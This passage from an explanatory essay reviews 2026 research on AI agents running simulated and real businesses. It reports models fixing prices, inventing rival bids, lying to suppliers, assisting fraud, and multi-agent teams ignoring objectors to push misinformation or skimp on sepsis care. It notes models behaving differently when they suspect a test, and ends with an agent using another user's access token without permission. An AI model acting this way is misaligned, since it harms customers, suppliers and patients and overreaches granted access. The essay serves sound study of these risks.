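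Fable 5 identified price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does. It is equally plausible that the model's training, like many people's upbringing, covered blatant fraud much better than subtler negotiating tricks, and one evaluation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

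When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed contrasted this with the cartels that came to light within days. Both could be true, because a model can be honest in most of the settings its developer tests and still collude when it has rivals and a profit target. OpenAI's models had the best record until September, when Andon Labs first saw one of them, GPT-6 Sol, lie to a supplier. Developers can clearly change how a model does business, but the change may not carry over to their next model.

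Opus 5 formed cartels and also lied to suppliers by inventing bids. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels but kept lying to suppliers. This would be a case of a nearest unblocked strategy, with one trick replacing another, only if the lying increased because collusion was no longer available, and nobody has shown that it did.

### Teams that drop what nobody was assigned

A company's division of labor may matter as much as its goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of AI agents behaves as well as a single copy of the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results concern its model Claude Opus 4.1.

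Ten of the twelve tasks that Shen and colleagues used asked for a consultant's proposal. They built these ten from cases in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher margins. A real lender had pursued the same goal through discriminatory loans. In the team version, AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them wrote the proposal. In the single-agent version, one agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing. An AI grader scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for how well it kept to the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

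The teams did better than single agents on business value but worse on ethics. The ethics gap was 2.92 points, nearly half the range of the scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that attempted the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a plan to expand a social media company, single agents averaged 6.53 for ethics and teams 3.41. On a plan to sell painkillers, the averages were 5.16 and 3.42.

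An AI grader might reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues asked people to rate the likely consequences of carrying out 74 of the proposals, without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. The AI grader's scores were 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap in the human ratings was about four-fifths as large. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, and their ratings of individual proposals agreed only moderately with the grader's (a correlation of 0.57), but the difference between teams and single agents doesn't depend on the AI grader's scores.

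The other two tasks needed no opinions. One was to build software that recommends news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams got more views by recommending more misinformation, and their treatment policies were the cheapest but missed the most cases of sepsis. In 30 of 50 runs, the single agent added fixed safeguards to its news system, such as a filter for sensational headlines, which the teams almost never did.

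The teams had not been told to ignore ethics, but judging by the transcripts, dividing up the work seems to have led them to do so. A manager split the job into parts, and an agent that only had to project revenue or search the web didn't consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that would maximize misinformation. The colleague approved it, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

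Yudkowsky expected human staff to restrain a company, and this experiment shows one way AI staff can fail to do so. Some agents objected, but the rest of the team could leave them out without consequence. Human firms also sideline objectors, but a person cut out of the emails can still go to a reporter or a regulator, while these agents had nobody outside to tell.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, from strict hierarchies to flat groups, and found that team structure made little difference. Simple extra rounds of review did not close the gap either.

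The choice of model mattered far more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap on the consultancy tasks shrank to about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, and the gap on the sepsis task nearly disappeared. The teams' advantage in business value shrank too, which suggests that much of it had come from proposals a single agent wouldn't write. On the news task, both single agents and teams behaved better, but the gap between them stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to that of Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and teams of GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Division of labour therefore sometimes makes a well-behaved model behave badly.

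### How much the wording matters

Employers rarely tell an employee simply to maximize a bank balance. If models misbehave only because someone gives them that order, employers can easily fix the problem by changing the order.

*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models for fraud in 159 situations from real American court cases. Each situation gave the model a chance to mislead somebody about an important fact, without telling it to. In one, the model had to decide whether to call product tests "independent" when the company had paid for them. Models recommended or assisted fraud 3.0% of the time when they only advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4% when they acted on their own. They concealed facts more often than they misstated them, and sometimes went ahead after recognizing the legal risk. Telling them to maximize profits or to act independently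 made fraud more common, while telling them to obey the law made it less common. Fraud rates for individual models ranged from almost nothing to over 40%.

These rates can't be compared with estimates of how many real companies commit fraud, because every scenario recreates a situation that had already led to a court case. The more useful finding is that the same models were about seven times as likely to act dishonestly (21.4%) as to recommend dishonesty (3.0%). Asking a system what it would do, as Thorstad did with GPT-4o, may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act.

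In a simple pricing game, telling AI agents to avoid collusion brought their average profits down to the competitive level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would earn. Agents told to maximize profit averaged 0.20, with wide variation, while agents also told to avoid collusion averaged 0.00. The first group charged about 5% more.

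The instruction may have worked so well because the agents in the game could only choose a price. Once they stopped colluding, they had no similar strategy left. Arbital made the same point about banning the centre square in noughts and crosses. A vending agent that can email, negotiate, refuse refunds and withhold goods has far more options, and a ban on cartels alone would leave most of them available.

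Köbis and colleagues also tested prohibitions in their experiments on die rolls and taxes, where AI models carried out far more of the fully dishonest instructions than human agents did. These experiments were part of a series of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Even a ban that named the specific form of cheating usually didn't end it. An employer who writes such bans therefore has to anticipate each kind of cheating, and will still miss some cases.

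Some of the same researchers have since studied outside checks. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues had 600 people instruct either a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls, at the possible expense of a charity. They then tested third parties who could observe the misconduct, and concluded that such observers can limit the damage. This restraint came from outside the agent, so the agent didn't need a conscience, but observers had to be able to recognize a false report, which is easy with dice.

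### Models that suspect a test

Many of these agents worked out that their customers weren't real. Fable 5 considered keeping money it owed because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". People lie in board games without becoming liars, and a model that thinks the whole business is a game may do things it would refuse to do to a real customer. Anthropic has also told Claude that exploiting a mistake in a training environment is usually acceptable, but warned that these environments can be hard to tell from real use.

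A model that suspects it is being tested might instead behave better than it would at work. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it wondered whether the simulation would punish it. The logs don't rule out either possibility, and the size of the effect probably differs between models. The number of cartels in the Arena is therefore weak evidence of how many the same models would form in a real market.

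By November 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to spoil the test. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and remembered details from its paper, such as every product's built-in sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and came twelfth. A system that was only maximizing its balance would have used what it remembered to earn more, but Fable 5.2 seems to have become more cautious instead.

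### With real money

Trials in real businesses avoid the make-believe of simulations, and so far AI systems have mostly lost money in them. Anthropic put AI agents in charge of vending machines in offices and newsrooms, where the customers, rather than the agents, looked for loopholes. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) records that people talked the agents into giving away stock and making illegal offers, with losses of more than $1,000. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that at the *Wall Street Journal*, where one agent ran the machine and another acted as its chief executive, the purchases included a PlayStation 5 and several bottles of wine.

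Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still struggle with a harder test. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own companies and run them for profit. Its early results in December 2026 covered fifteen businesses, including one that printed funeral programmes the same day. Together they had made twelve sales and lost about $2,700. The businesses were new, and most human start-ups also lose money at first. But none had made more than four sales, so they can't yet show what a superhuman optimizer would do in a market.

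### Familiar tricks in a small world

In these experiments, AI agents fixed prices, invented rival bids, refused refunds, kept goods they hadn't paid for and tried to make a competitor dependent on them. Businesspeople have done all of this for centuries, and the models learned about business largely from what people have written. The measured score sometimes rose and the people on the other side of the deal lost out, so the answer to the first two of the five questions from the start is often yes. The answer to the third, whether the solution was far from anything the people who wrote the rule had pictured, is no. If the harm had been real, it would have amounted to some overpriced water and a few unpaid refunds.

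A simulated vending machine business leaves little room for bizarre solutions. The agent in the cauldron story could build helpers, but an agent in Vending-Bench can only use the tools it is given, mostly to send emails, buy stock and set prices. It can't lobby for a new law or buy other companies. Arbital's prediction of repeated loopholes applies only to settings with too many options for anyone to list, and the designers of a simulation have to list most of them. The absence of bizarre solutions is therefore weak evidence that the models wouldn't look for them elsewhere.

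The sepsis and news tasks come closer to fitting the argument about neglected variables. In both, a team of agents that meant no harm sacrificed something important to improve the number it was pursuing. These aren't new extremes either, since anyone could have predicted that cutting treatment costs might endanger patients. But they do show that AI agents can repeat the pattern in Bristol, where an eye hospital met its target at the expense of patients the target didn't cover, even when each agent would have objected if it had been given the whole problem.

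The clearest example of a model getting past an obstacle came from a programming test. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to submit a change to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but hadn't given it the credentials to do so. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the model found another user's access token and used it without permission, rather than asking for access.
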